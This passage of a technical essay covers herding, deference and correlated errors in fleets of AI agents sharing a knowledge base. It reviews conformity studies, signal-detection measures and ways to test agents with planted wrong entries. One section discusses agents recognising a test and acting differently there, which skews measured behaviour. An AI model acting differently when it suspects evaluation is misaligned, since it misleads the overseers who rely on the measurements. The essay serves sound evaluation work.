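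### What carries over to agents

The effect of the payment rule should carry over best to AI agents, because it depends on which choice earns more, not on anything specific to people. Training on reward may well make it stronger. Anderson and Holt's players guessed against a cascade at a cost of perhaps a dollar and played for about an hour, while an agent in training can face the same kind of choice thousands of times. What agents can see should also matter, since they can't copy a guess they aren't shown.

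The human tendency to resist is less likely to carry over to trained agents. An agent that overrides the 90% entry on one contrary observation is wrong 79% of the time, so a reward for accuracy will train away that habit, along with buying inspections that don't pay for themselves. In the laboratory, these mistakes kept information flowing, so training agents to be individually more accurate can make a fleet's cascades longer. Search agents in *EchoSpec* gave up most of their correct answers when they met repeated false pages, which suggests that some models have little of this resistance to begin with. Researchers have now run the urn game on language models too, and an operator can test its own agents in the same way.

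People also differ from one another. Duffy and colleagues found that some people always drew a ball and others always looked at the guesses, so any sizable group had a few members whose choices revealed fresh evidence. Copies of one model are likely to share a threshold for deferring. If the evidence for an entry is just above that threshold, none of them will act on a contrary observation.

Making the agents more random wouldn't restore the benefit. If each agent overrode the entry 10% of the time regardless of what it observed, a fleet of 200 would produce about 20 overrides whether the entry was right or wrong. The cascade breaks in Goeree and colleagues' experiment were useful because people with contrary evidence were more likely to make them.

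## Testing how strongly a fleet's agents defer

Researchers have also run herding experiments on language models, and the results seem to contradict one another. In a trading game, models hardly ever followed the crowd, even when they should have. When models recommended songs, they generally followed it much more than people do.

### Trading assets and recommending songs

Hansen and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, using language models instead of people (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025). They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and traders act one at a time. Each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, the same accuracy as a maintenance agent's observation, and sees earlier trades but not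 the signals behind them. A trader makes a cascade decision when it would make the same trade whatever its signal.

| How the price responds to trades | Share of the models' decisions in which following the crowd was best | Cascade decisions, models | Cascade decisions, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 0% | 9% | 19% |
| Only slightly | 37% | 0% | 12% |
| Not at all | 38% | 0% | Professionals did not play this version |

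All of the models' cascade decisions went against the crowd. A model that considers only its own signal never values the asset at more than 70, so once enough purchases push the price above that, it sells even on good news. When the price stayed fixed, the game was almost the same as the cascade model of the maintenance log, and a trader should have copied the majority once purchases outnumbered sales by two, or the reverse. The models still followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. In nearly two-thirds of their written explanations, they calculated the asset's value from the signal alone.

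However, a maintenance agent that behaved like these models would override the 90% entry after a single contrary observation, and the fleet would make 60 wrong repairs on average instead of 20.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found the opposite problem. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one, for 168,480 agents built on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and recommended the ones it liked. Each model had one population of 1,440 agents that saw no recommendations from others and sixteen populations of 720 that saw running counts of recommendations. In eight of those sixteen, the most recommended songs were listed first.

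Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the counts pulled recommendations away from those of the independent population. On average, the pull was about nine times as strong as in the human experiment when songs were in random order, and about four times as strong when they were ordered by popularity. For all 13 models, when songs were ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. In 15 of the 16 human populations, choices moved back towards independent taste in the second half, but the models' choices did not do so consistently. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark, because people listened to the music and could sample as many songs as they liked.

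### Why the results differ

Prices are part of the explanation. A rising price makes it less profitable to buy what everyone else has bought, while following a popularity count carries no such penalty. But the trading models also ignored the crowd when the price never moved, so there must be other reasons.

One reason is probably that the trading instructions stated how reliable the private signal was, which gave the models an easy calculation, but left them to work out how informative other people's trades were. Hansen and Lee also asked each model what it would do on good news and on bad news, which may have prompted two different answers. The song experiment had no right answer and no stated reliability, and an agent knew only the title and count of a song it hadn't read. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, herding declined but didn't disappear.

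*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models on medical, legal and investment decisions. For each decision, a model had one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers. The models knew how reliable each source was, and the clue and each adviser were equally reliable. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the correct weight.

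| Task | Reliability of each source | Weight on private clue | Weight on each adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |

When signals were right 70% of the time, as in the trading game, these models favored their own evidence only slightly, and at these weights two advisers would outweigh the private clue. Stating how reliable other sources are therefore seems to make models use them, though only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in both experiments. The distortion in the legal task is small in absolute terms because the sources were so weak, even though the result looks like strong conformity. In log-odds, a weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if she were right 58% of the time. This matters when the evidence is balanced. When one adviser contradicted the private clue, the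 models sided with the clue 61% of the time in the investment task and 40% in the legal one.

Models also defer more when they can't check an answer themselves, for example when it is a half-remembered date rather than a calculation they can redo. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 models answer questions alone and then again after hearing that several peers all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer on 23% of the general-knowledge questions they had got right, 55% of the hard science questions and 71% of the questions about obscure facts. Across 57 subjects in the general-knowledge test, the models conformed less in subjects where they were more accurate (a correlation of −0.92).

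Deference also depends on the model, and the trading and song experiments had no models in common. In the song experiment, models that scored higher on a general capability index herded less. With the ordered list, GPT-5 herded about as much as humans, while Gemma 3 4B herded more than eight times as much. Hashemi and colleagues expect better models to herd less on simple tasks like theirs, but warn that harder tasks and incentives to conform could have the opposite effect. A maintenance agent can read a gauge, which should make it defer less, but it also has a knowledge base described as authoritative in its instructions, which should make it defer more. An operator can't determine from the published figures which effect is stronger in its own fleet.

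### Labels, dates and plausible errors

Small differences in the agents' instructions can change the result completely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, passed medical cases down a line of five agents. The second recommended the correct treatment from clinical guidelines. The third, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. The fourth checked for safety problems, and the fifth wrote the final plan. When the last two agents were told nothing about the clinician's standing, the final plan was wrong in none of ten runs. When their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, it was wrong in all ten, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be mistaken.

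A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, even with only ten runs. The bigger limitation is that the clinician was always wrong, so the experiment can't show how often the same label would have helped.

Labels had much less effect in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026). Four small models saw answers from six peers who disagreed with one another. The models abandoned 16% of their right answers, and 21% when one peer was labeled as, for example, a team leader. A label beside one name in a list is probably a weaker cue than a description in an agent's own instructions, where many operators tell agents to trust the knowledge base.

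An entry's date can matter more than its source. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a stored note with an outdated fact, such as the wrong meeting room, along with the current value from an authoritative tool. The three larger models almost never followed a plain outdated note. But when the note was dated later than the current value, the two largest followed it 52 and 56 percentage points more often, averaged over other changes to the note. A date one day newer was enough to mislead them. An official-sounding source added only 12 to 14 points. The larger models read dates more accurately, which seems to have made them easier to mislead. In a fleet, fixing a typo in an old runbook could give it a newer date than the readings that contradict it.

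The planted error also has to be believable. In *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025), models that saw a single peer's answer changed their own 48% of the time when the peer gave the answer they had considered second most likely, and 29% when it gave the one they had considered least likely. An operator who tests agents with absurd entries will underestimate how much they defer to plausible ones.

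Anthropic's experiment with one lying scout compared the listening agent's accuracy with that of two fixed policies. One trusted every report, and the other ignored a scout as soon as two others contradicted it. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions per episode, and nothing in its instructions suggested that a scout might be unreliable. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and knowing who was lying. A fleet operator can use the same kind of baseline. An agent that always follows the entry is right 90% of the time, so a more elaborate agent should at least match that.

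### Planting right and wrong entries

To test its own agents, an operator can plant cases for which it already knows the right repair. It should do this in a copy of the knowledge base with write-back turned off, so that no working agent reads a false entry. Each case has an entry that is right or wrong and local evidence that is sound or misleading:

| Entry | Local evidence | Share of real cases | What the case tests |
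|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 63% | Whether the agent overrides for no reason |
| Right | Misleading | 27% | Whether it overrides by mistake |
| Wrong | Sound | 7% | Whether it defers by mistake |
| Wrong | Misleading | 3% | Nothing it could detect, since both point to the wrong repair |

The shares come from the running example. They matter because a test usually contains far more conflicts than ordinary work. If an agent's evidence contradicts 30% of the right entries, and the agent overrides half of those and none of the others, it overrides 15% of right entries overall.

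The operator then records two rates. The *correct override rate* is the share of wrong entries that the agent overrides, and the *mistaken override rate* is the share of right entries that it overrides. With two possible repairs, they determine its accuracy:

accuracy = 0.9 × (1 − mistaken override rate) + 0.1 × correct override rate

| Agent | Correct override rate | Mistaken override rate | Accuracy | Wrong repairs out of 200 if the entry is right | Wrong repairs if it is wrong |
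|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 200 |
| Selective | 60% | 5% | 91.5% | 10 | 80 |
| Quick to override | 85% | 30% | 71.5% | 60 | 30 |

An operator that tested only with wrong entries would choose the agent that is quick to override, although it is by far the least accurate. Right entries are nine times as common as wrong ones, so overriding improves accuracy only if the correct override rate is more than nine times the mistaken override rate. The selective agent meets this condition, with a ratio of 12.

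On average the selective agent is only slightly better than one that always defers, but its failures are much less severe because 120 of the 200 machines still get the right repair when the entry is wrong. The operator would also see about 120 overrides instead of about 10, which makes the bad entry easy to spot. Both advantages depend on the agents not all making the same mistake.

A single rate can be a misleading measure of how an agent defers. Qu and colleagues found that when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 96% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18%. But when the peers were right, Qwen corrected 98% of its wrong answers and Gemma corrected only 5%. Neither model did much to distinguish good advice from bad.

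An agent can have a low correct override rate and still be weighing the evidence properly. With a single 70% observation, it should never override the 90% entry. Even overriding after three unanimous contrary inspections catches just 34% of wrong entries, with a mistaken override rate of 2.7%. The test should therefore include cases with stronger and weaker evidence. It should also record whether the agent files a conflict report whenever its evidence disagrees with the entry. An agent that files one has done its job even if it defers, because its evidence isn't lost.

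The operator should run the test before and after training on any new reward. Describing the reward in a prompt is not a good substitute for training on it. When Hansen and Lee told models that their winnings were worthless, or worth a million pounds a unit, the models traded much as they had before.

### Separating judgment from willingness to dissent

Two agents can have different override rates because one is better at recognizing wrong entries, or because it simply needs less evidence before it overrides. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. *Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well an agent tells wrong entries from right ones. The *criterion* (*c*) measures how reluctant it is to override. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses both to study when language models act. With *H* for the correct override rate and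 *F* for the mistaken one, the formulas are

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An agent that ignores its evidence has equal override rates and a d′ of zero, however often it overrides. A positive *c* means the agent is cautious about overriding.

The selective agent has a d′ of 1.90 and a *c* of 0.70, while the agent that is quick to override has a d′ of 1.56 and a *c* of −0.26. The second agent is only a little worse at telling right entries from wrong ones, and nearly all its extra errors come from overriding too readily. If it kept the same sensitivity but used the best criterion for entries that are 90% likely to be right, it would override 27% of wrong entries and 1.4% of right ones, and its accuracy would rise from 71.5% to 91.4%. Overriding somewhat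 less would also raise the selective agent's accuracy, to 92.6%.

The remedy depends on which number is at fault. Hussain and Nielbo tested six ways of making models resist wrong peers, and measured both how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong and how often it accepted a right answer from them. All five methods that asked for an immediate answer traded one for the other. Applying the formulas to their averages gives a rough idea of what changed:

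| Questions and method | Kept a right answer against wrong peers | Failed to accept a right answer from peers | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, no intervention | 74.9% | 40.4% | 0.91 | −0.21 |
| General knowledge, "Reflection" prompt | 82.8% | 55.7% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences, no intervention | 70.7% | 37.1% | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences, reasoning first | 77.9% | 27.5% | 1.37 | −0.09 |

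The Reflection prompt, the strongest published method of the six, made models less likely to change their answers but no better at judging when they should. Reasoning step by step improved that judgment, but only in subjects where the models could work out the answer. The d′ values are approximate because Hussain and Nielbo showed models wrong peers on questions they had got right alone and right peers on questions they had got wrong, which were probably harder. Still, the pattern suggests that telling maintenance agents to be more skeptical would mostly change *c*, while giving them a better gauge could raise d′. Hussain and Nielbo expect tools and retrieval to raise d′ too, but haven't tested this.

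An operator can learn more by varying the evidence. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* plots how often a model acts as a function of a score for the strength of the evidence. The steepness of the curve corresponds to sensitivity, and the point where it crosses 50% to the criterion. In the maintenance fleet, an agent rewarded only for accuracy should switch from deferring to overriding at a net three contrary observations. If it defers at four and overrides at five, it is behaving as if its agreement weight were between 0.35 and 0.43. The operator can therefore estimate the effect of a complicated reward without working through its formula. However, the estimate describes the agent's behavior, and some of its deference may predate the reward training, as it did in *EchoSpec*.

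The test should use the same settings as the working fleet, including *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 trials on three models and found that raising the temperature changed both sensitivity and the criterion.

### How many cases a test needs

An operator needs about 90 wrong entries to measure a correct override rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points, and about 460 right entries to measure a mistaken override rate of 5% to within 2 points. To have a four-in-five chance of showing that the selective agent's 91.5% accuracy is better than the 90% from always deferring, the operator would need about 2,100 cases. Ideally, these would include four right entries for every wrong one, because right entries make up most of the agent's real work. Showing that the agent that is quick to override does worse than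 always deferring takes only about 50 cases.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. Running one planted case on 200 copies of an agent mostly measures how the model responds to that case. Cases made from the same template have a similar problem. Hu and Ramachandran built 150 test scenarios for each of their two suites from 33 templates. Allowing for the similarity within each template widened their margins of error by a factor of 1.1 to 2.2. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many cases, so writing more kinds of fault is better than repeating the same few with different machine names.

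Very small samples also make d′ harder to use, because they often produce rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. If an agent overrides 12 of 20 wrong entries and none of 20 right ones, the corrected d′ is 2.2. If it overrides 120 of 200 wrong entries and none of 200 right ones, the observed rates are the same but the corrected d′ is 3.1. Operators should therefore report the counts with d′ and compare d′ only between tests of similar size.

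### Agents that recognize a test

If an agent suspects that someone has planted an error, it may check the entry more carefully or trust it less than it would in ordinary work. The measured override rates would be too high, and the operator would underestimate how much the fleet defers. Well-known experiments are especially easy to recognize. The trading game was published in 2009, so the models may have learned about it in training. Hashemi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by generating new songs.

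The most realistic test cases are knowledge base entries that were wrong and later corrected. An operator can restore the old versions in a test copy of the knowledge base and replay the logs and sensor readings from that time. This preserves the ordinary formatting, dates and missing details that invented cases often get wrong. Restored entries overrepresent errors that people notice, so the operator still needs some invented ones. Each agent should see at most one planted case and keep no memory of it, because an agent that sees several wrong entries in a row could learn to distrust the knowledge base during the test.

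To check whether the planted cases look like tests, the operator can mix them with ordinary ones, remove the results, and ask another copy of the same model to pick out the planted ones. If the model does much better than chance, the planted cases need to look more like ordinary ones. The operator can also tell a random half of the agents that they are in a test. A large difference in override rates between the two halves would show that recognizing a test affects how often agents override. If the rates were the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agents who weren't told might have guessed.

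Random checks of real work avoid the problem of planted cases, as long as the agents don't know which machines a technician will visit. The technician finds out which repair was right whether or not the agent deferred, and the operator can calculate the same two rates from the results. The checks are expensive, though, because only one entry in ten is wrong. Finding 90 wrong entries would mean checking about 900 different ones, and visiting more machines with the same fault would add little.

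## Measuring how correlated the agents' errors are

When the entry is wrong, a fleet of 200 of the selective agents described above makes about 80 wrong repairs if the agents err independently. If they all err together or not at all, the fleet makes either 0 or 200. The override rates are the same in both cases because they describe each agent separately, so an operator also needs to measure the error correlation, ρ.

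### How disagreement lowers a group's error

Suppose several agents estimate a number whose true value is *y*. Agent *i* estimates *xᵢ*, and the group's answer is the average, *m*. Each agent's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

*xᵢ* − *y* = (*xᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*)

Square both sides and average over the agents. The product of the two parts drops out, because the distances from the average add up to zero. That leaves

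(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)²

When a group's answer is the average of its agents' estimates, its squared error equals the agents' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their estimates. Krogh and Vedelsby published this decomposition for neural networks in 1994. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why AI forecasters gain little from pooling their answers if they have all read the same documents. If two agents estimate a temperature of 70 degrees as 72 and 74, their average squared error is 10, their disagreement is 1 and the group's squared error is 9. If they estimate 66 and 74, their average squared error and disagreement are both 16, so the group's squared error is 0.

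For the maintenance fleet, a wrong repair counts as 1 and a right one as 0. Agents that all follow the entry have an average error of 0.1 and never disagree, so the group's error is also 0.1. Agents that follow their own observations have an average error of 0.3, but subtracting their disagreement of about 0.21 leaves a group error of about 0.09.

More disagreement makes a group more accurate only if it comes from information rather than noise. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) repeats the critics' point that the formula is an algebraic identity, whose three terms can't vary independently, and mentions forecasting data in which groups with a wider spread had larger errors. Random noise can produce this pattern. Adding independent noise of variance *s* to each of *n* estimates raises the average error by *s* but the disagreement by only *s*(1 − 1/*n*), so the group's error rises by *s*/*n*.

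Hong and Page argued in 2004 that a group of diverse problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. In their model, each solver starts from the point where the others got stuck. The best solvers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places. The argument's weakness is its assumption that at every point short of the best solution, someone in the pool can find an improvement. This almost guarantees that a large, varied group will succeed, but real agents may all share a blind spot.

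### What 200 votes are worth

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) applies to votes between two answers. If voters err independently and each is right with the same probability *p*, above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters, *n*, grows. This is because the share of right votes averages *p*, and its standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), shrinks. For the maintenance fleet's 200 observations, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a pooled vote there is almost never wrong.

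Votes based on the same evidence aren't independent in the way the theorem requires. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) cites a result by Dietrich and List that shared evidence can mislead even perfectly competent jurors, however many there are. Likewise, any number of agents that read the entry perfectly and rely on it alone will be right 90% of the time.

A short calculation shows how much correlation costs. If each agent's error has variance *v* and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* errors has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *k* independent errors has variance *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of opinions*:

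*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 200 agents, the equivalent number of independent agents is 9.6 at ρ = 0.1 and 3.3 at ρ = 0.3. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 a million agents are equivalent to no more than ten independent ones.

Deference alone can produce correlations of this size. Suppose each agent copies the entry with some fixed probability and otherwise follows its own observation:

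| Chance that an agent copies the entry | Each agent's error rate | ρ | Effective number, out of 200 | Chance of a wrong majority if the entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0 | 200 | Almost none |
| 20% | 26% | 0.02 | 42 | 4% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.14 | 7 | Almost certain |
| 80% | 14% | 0.48 | 2 | Almost certain |
| 100% | 10% | 1 | 1 | Certain |

More copying makes each agent more accurate but makes the vote less informative. A wrong entry usually gets a majority when the copying rate is above about 29%.

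The same ρ can raise the majority's error rate by different amounts, depending on how the agents' errors are linked. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use a model in which all agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. If observations are right 70% of the time, the majority of a very large fleet is wrong 3% of the time at ρ = 0.1 and 9% at ρ = 0.3. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give each agent a hidden score with a common part and a private part, and the agent errs if its score passes a cutoff. In their model, the majority is wrong about 10% and 22% of the time at the same values of ρ, close to the error rates of nine and three independent votes. The effective number is therefore a good guide if a common factor contributes a little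 to every error, but it is too pessimistic if agents usually err separately and occasionally all fail together.

### Calculating ρ from a test

An operator can estimate ρ by giving several agents the same large set of faults and counting how many agents are wrong on each one. Suppose there are ten agents, and they are wrong 20% of the time overall. If they err independently, the variance across faults in the share of wrong agents should be 0.2 × 0.8/10 = 0.016. If the actual variance is 0.048, three times as large, then 1 + 9ρ = 3 and ρ is about 0.22. The operator should also look at the counts themselves, since a few faults on which all ten agents fail would suggest the pattern in Liu and colleagues' model.

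The test needs many different faults. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the estimate settled after about 200 questions, but those models were wrong about a third of the time. If a fleet's entries are 90% reliable, the test needs either more faults or extra wrong entries, which the operator then weights back to their normal share.

### What researchers have measured

Most published figures come from giving several models the same questions. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models used as judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used forecasts, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three agents decide the outcomes of events that people had bet on. The last column applies the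 formula above.

| Source | Whose errors | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Kohli | Nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* | Three agents | 0.53–0.69 | 1.3–1.5 of 3 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three models | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |

Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. People's errors seem less correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent votes on these tasks, and *The Oracle's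 Fingerprint* puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar models *algorithmic monoculture*. Buying models from several companies only partly reduces the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges failed on the same hard questions. This supports Hong and Page's premise that top performers are alike. But the best single judge matched or beat the full panel on every task, so the panel's limited diversity gave it no advantage over the ablest judge.

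Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and common misconceptions. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and answers from models in different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. These are correlations between the hidden scores, so they look higher than the other figures. For agents that are right 80% of the time, 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary error correlation of about 0.37, which is close to Kohli's figure.

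Li and Hai also found that the correlation can differ between good and bad cases, which can change what a unanimous vote means. Suppose nine agents review a procedure. If it is sound, each approves it independently with probability 0.8. If it is flawed, they all approve it with probability 0.2 because of a shared blind spot, and otherwise they all reject it. All nine will approve about 13% of sound procedures and 20% of flawed ones, so unanimous approval is slight evidence of a flaw. Eight approvals out of nine would show that the procedure is sound, because the agents never split over a flawed one.

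Some correlation arises because certain cases are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline, and that difficulty has meaning only relative to a particular group of models and questions. This may explain why two results seem to conflict. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question, and found that it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main task. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, inferred difficulty from the models' own errors, and found that it explained most of the excess joint failures. Whether shared errors come from difficulty doesn't change how often a fleet fails together, but it affects the remedy, because a different model won't help with a fault that confuses every model.

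### Finding where the correlation comes from

The agents in a fleet can err together because they run on the same model, because they read the same text, or because training rewarded agreement. Bara measured the first two in an experiment in which copies of a small Claude model read memos about a fictional company and worked out its revenue. The memos were themselves slightly off, and the model made arithmetic mistakes. If σ² is the variance of the memo's error, ν² the variance of the reading error, and γ the correlation between two copies' reading errors, then

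ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

If the copies had misread a memo independently (γ = 0), ρ would have been 0.33, and any number of copies reading it would have been as informative as at most about three independent reports. The measured γ was 0.72, which raises ρ to 0.81 and lowers that limit to 1.2. When Bara combined 32 reports on one memo as if they were independent, the 95% intervals contained the true revenue only 26% of the time.

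Agents that retrieve the same text can act alike even if they never communicate. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song gave trading agents the same market data and varied how many of their retrieved documents overlapped. The correlation between the agents' trades rose from 0.04 with no overlap to 0.41 with complete overlap, but profit did not consistently improve. Correlated trades do not necessarily mean correlated errors. Beaumaster and Schrater found a similar pattern in records of human forecasters. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, while pairs who shared only the same training showed no excess.

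An operator can look for the causes of correlated errors in its own fleet by removing one possible cause at a time and measuring ρ again. To test the effect of a shared entry, it can remove the entry from a test copy of the knowledge base or give each agent a different source on the same question. To test the effect of the reward, it can run a version of the model trained without any agreement weight. To test the effect of the shared model, it can give the same cases to agents built on different models and calculate the correlation between their errors.

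Suppose each maintenance agent makes three independent inspections. The expected results are:

| Entry | Agreement weight | ρ | Average wrong repairs, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |
| Present | 0 | 0.44 | 18 |
| Absent | Either | 0 | 43 |

The reward more than doubles ρ but adds only two wrong repairs on average, so an operator that tracks accuracy alone would hardly notice. The operator should also test different agreement weights both with and without the entry. Changing the weight has no effect when the entry is gone, so someone who ran only that comparison would conclude that the reward was harmless. As with planted entries, the test cases must include evidence strong enough to justify an override.

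Calculating ρ separately for cases where the entry was right and cases where it was wrong is a check that takes less work. In the middle row of the table, ρ falls to zero within each group, because agents facing an equally good or bad entry differ only in their own inspections. Correlation that disappears after this split comes from the entry, while any that remains comes from the model or from hard cases. Swapping in a different model helps to separate those two causes.

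### When shared errors help

Whether correlation is harmful depends on how the mistakes combine. Beaumaster and Schrater prove that if an extra error does less harm once others have occurred, errors that tend to occur together are better than independent ones. If an extra error does more harm, they are worse. They illustrate this with two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time:

| When the task fails | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
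|---|---|---|
| If either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |
| Only if both are wrong | 4% | 20% |

If the 200 machines form one production line that stops when any of them is broken, deference is clearly better. The line runs 90% of the time if every agent follows the entry, but less than once in a billion times if the agents err independently at the same 10% rate. If only one machine needs to work, deference fails 10% of the time and independent agents practically never fail. If each wrong repair does the same harm regardless of the other repairs, correlation doesn't change the average total harm, only how much the total varies.

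Correlation can also help in financial markets. In a simulation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. The models tended to make similar trades, but they based those trades on accurate information.

More accurate models don't necessarily make better backups for each other. Beaumaster and Schrater had language models read transcripts of the card game Hanabi and infer which of two hint conventions each player was using. From the weakest model to the strongest, the error rate on players who had given some evidence of their convention fell from 32% to 11%. The chance that three copies of a model all misread such a player fell only from 16% to 9%. If the strongest model's copies had made independent errors, that chance would have been 0.15%. Most of the strongest model's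 errors were ones that all three copies made.

### When all the agents are copies of one model

These results support a serious objection to protecting dissent in a fleet of copies. If the copies would all have reached the same conclusion anyway, a reward for deference suppresses very little. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance". Asked to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group was free to build anything impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program for rendering images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

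But in these trials the agents started from the same or very similar instructions, whereas each maintenance agent sees its own machine. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because their contexts will differ. Li and colleagues tested this with three agents that used the same model and prompt. On each forecasting question, every agent received the same half of the documents and a separate share of the rest. With sampling randomness turned off, their disagreement before discussion was still 72% of its usual level. When all three read all the documents, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of the disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

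Dividing the documents also reduced the forecasts' average squared error from 0.182 to 0.165 on 250 questions. Some of that improvement came from how the agents communicated. Agents with identical documents did just as well on those questions when they exchanged arguments but not probabilities, though they still did worse on a second set.

Bara's experiment gives more direct evidence that copies of one model can make nearly independent errors when they read different documents. The experimenters calculated 95% intervals by treating the reports of 16 copies as independent. These intervals contained the truth 93% of the time when each copy read a separate memo about the same company, but 40% of the time when all 16 read the same memo.

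A difference in context is useful for this purpose only if it carries evidence. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents the same proof that a server had recovered. With one model, every agent in all 24 groups sent its job there, although that server could handle only six jobs and another had room for two. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without instructions for using it, spread the jobs out. That is enough for dividing jobs between servers, but a random number gives a maintenance agent no evidence about which repair is right.

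The stronger the entry, the more independent the agents' errors must be for their observations to outweigh it. If the entry is wrong, 70% of observations should contradict it and 30% support it, a net 40%. Each observation has a log-odds weight of 0.85, so *k* effective observations should carry a weight of about 0.34*k* against the entry. To outweigh the entry's 2.20, *k* must be at least 6.5, which requires ρ below about 0.15. To make an operator 95% sure that the entry is wrong, *k* must be about 15 and ρ below about 0.06. Adding agents barely changes these limits, because *k* can't exceed 1/ρ. The limits are approximate because discounting evidence in this way is exact only for normally distributed errors with equal variances and correlations, as Bara shows.

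The ρ in this calculation is the correlation between errors on different machines, given which repair is right. Most published figures measure errors on the same question, which is closer to 200 agents reading one entry than to 200 agents inspecting 200 machines. These figures probably overstate the problem for agents whose evidence really differs, such as customer-service agents hearing different people's accounts. They may be about right for machines of the same make, where one misleading symptom could fool every copy of the model. An operator can find out how correlated its agents' errors are by keeping the raw readings and having a technician or a different model interpret a sample of them.

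## Deciding what may enter the shared knowledge base

If an agent writes a mistaken conclusion into the shared knowledge base, all 200 agents can repeat it. An operator can limit this by controlling which claims become entries.

### Four decisions about a proposed entry

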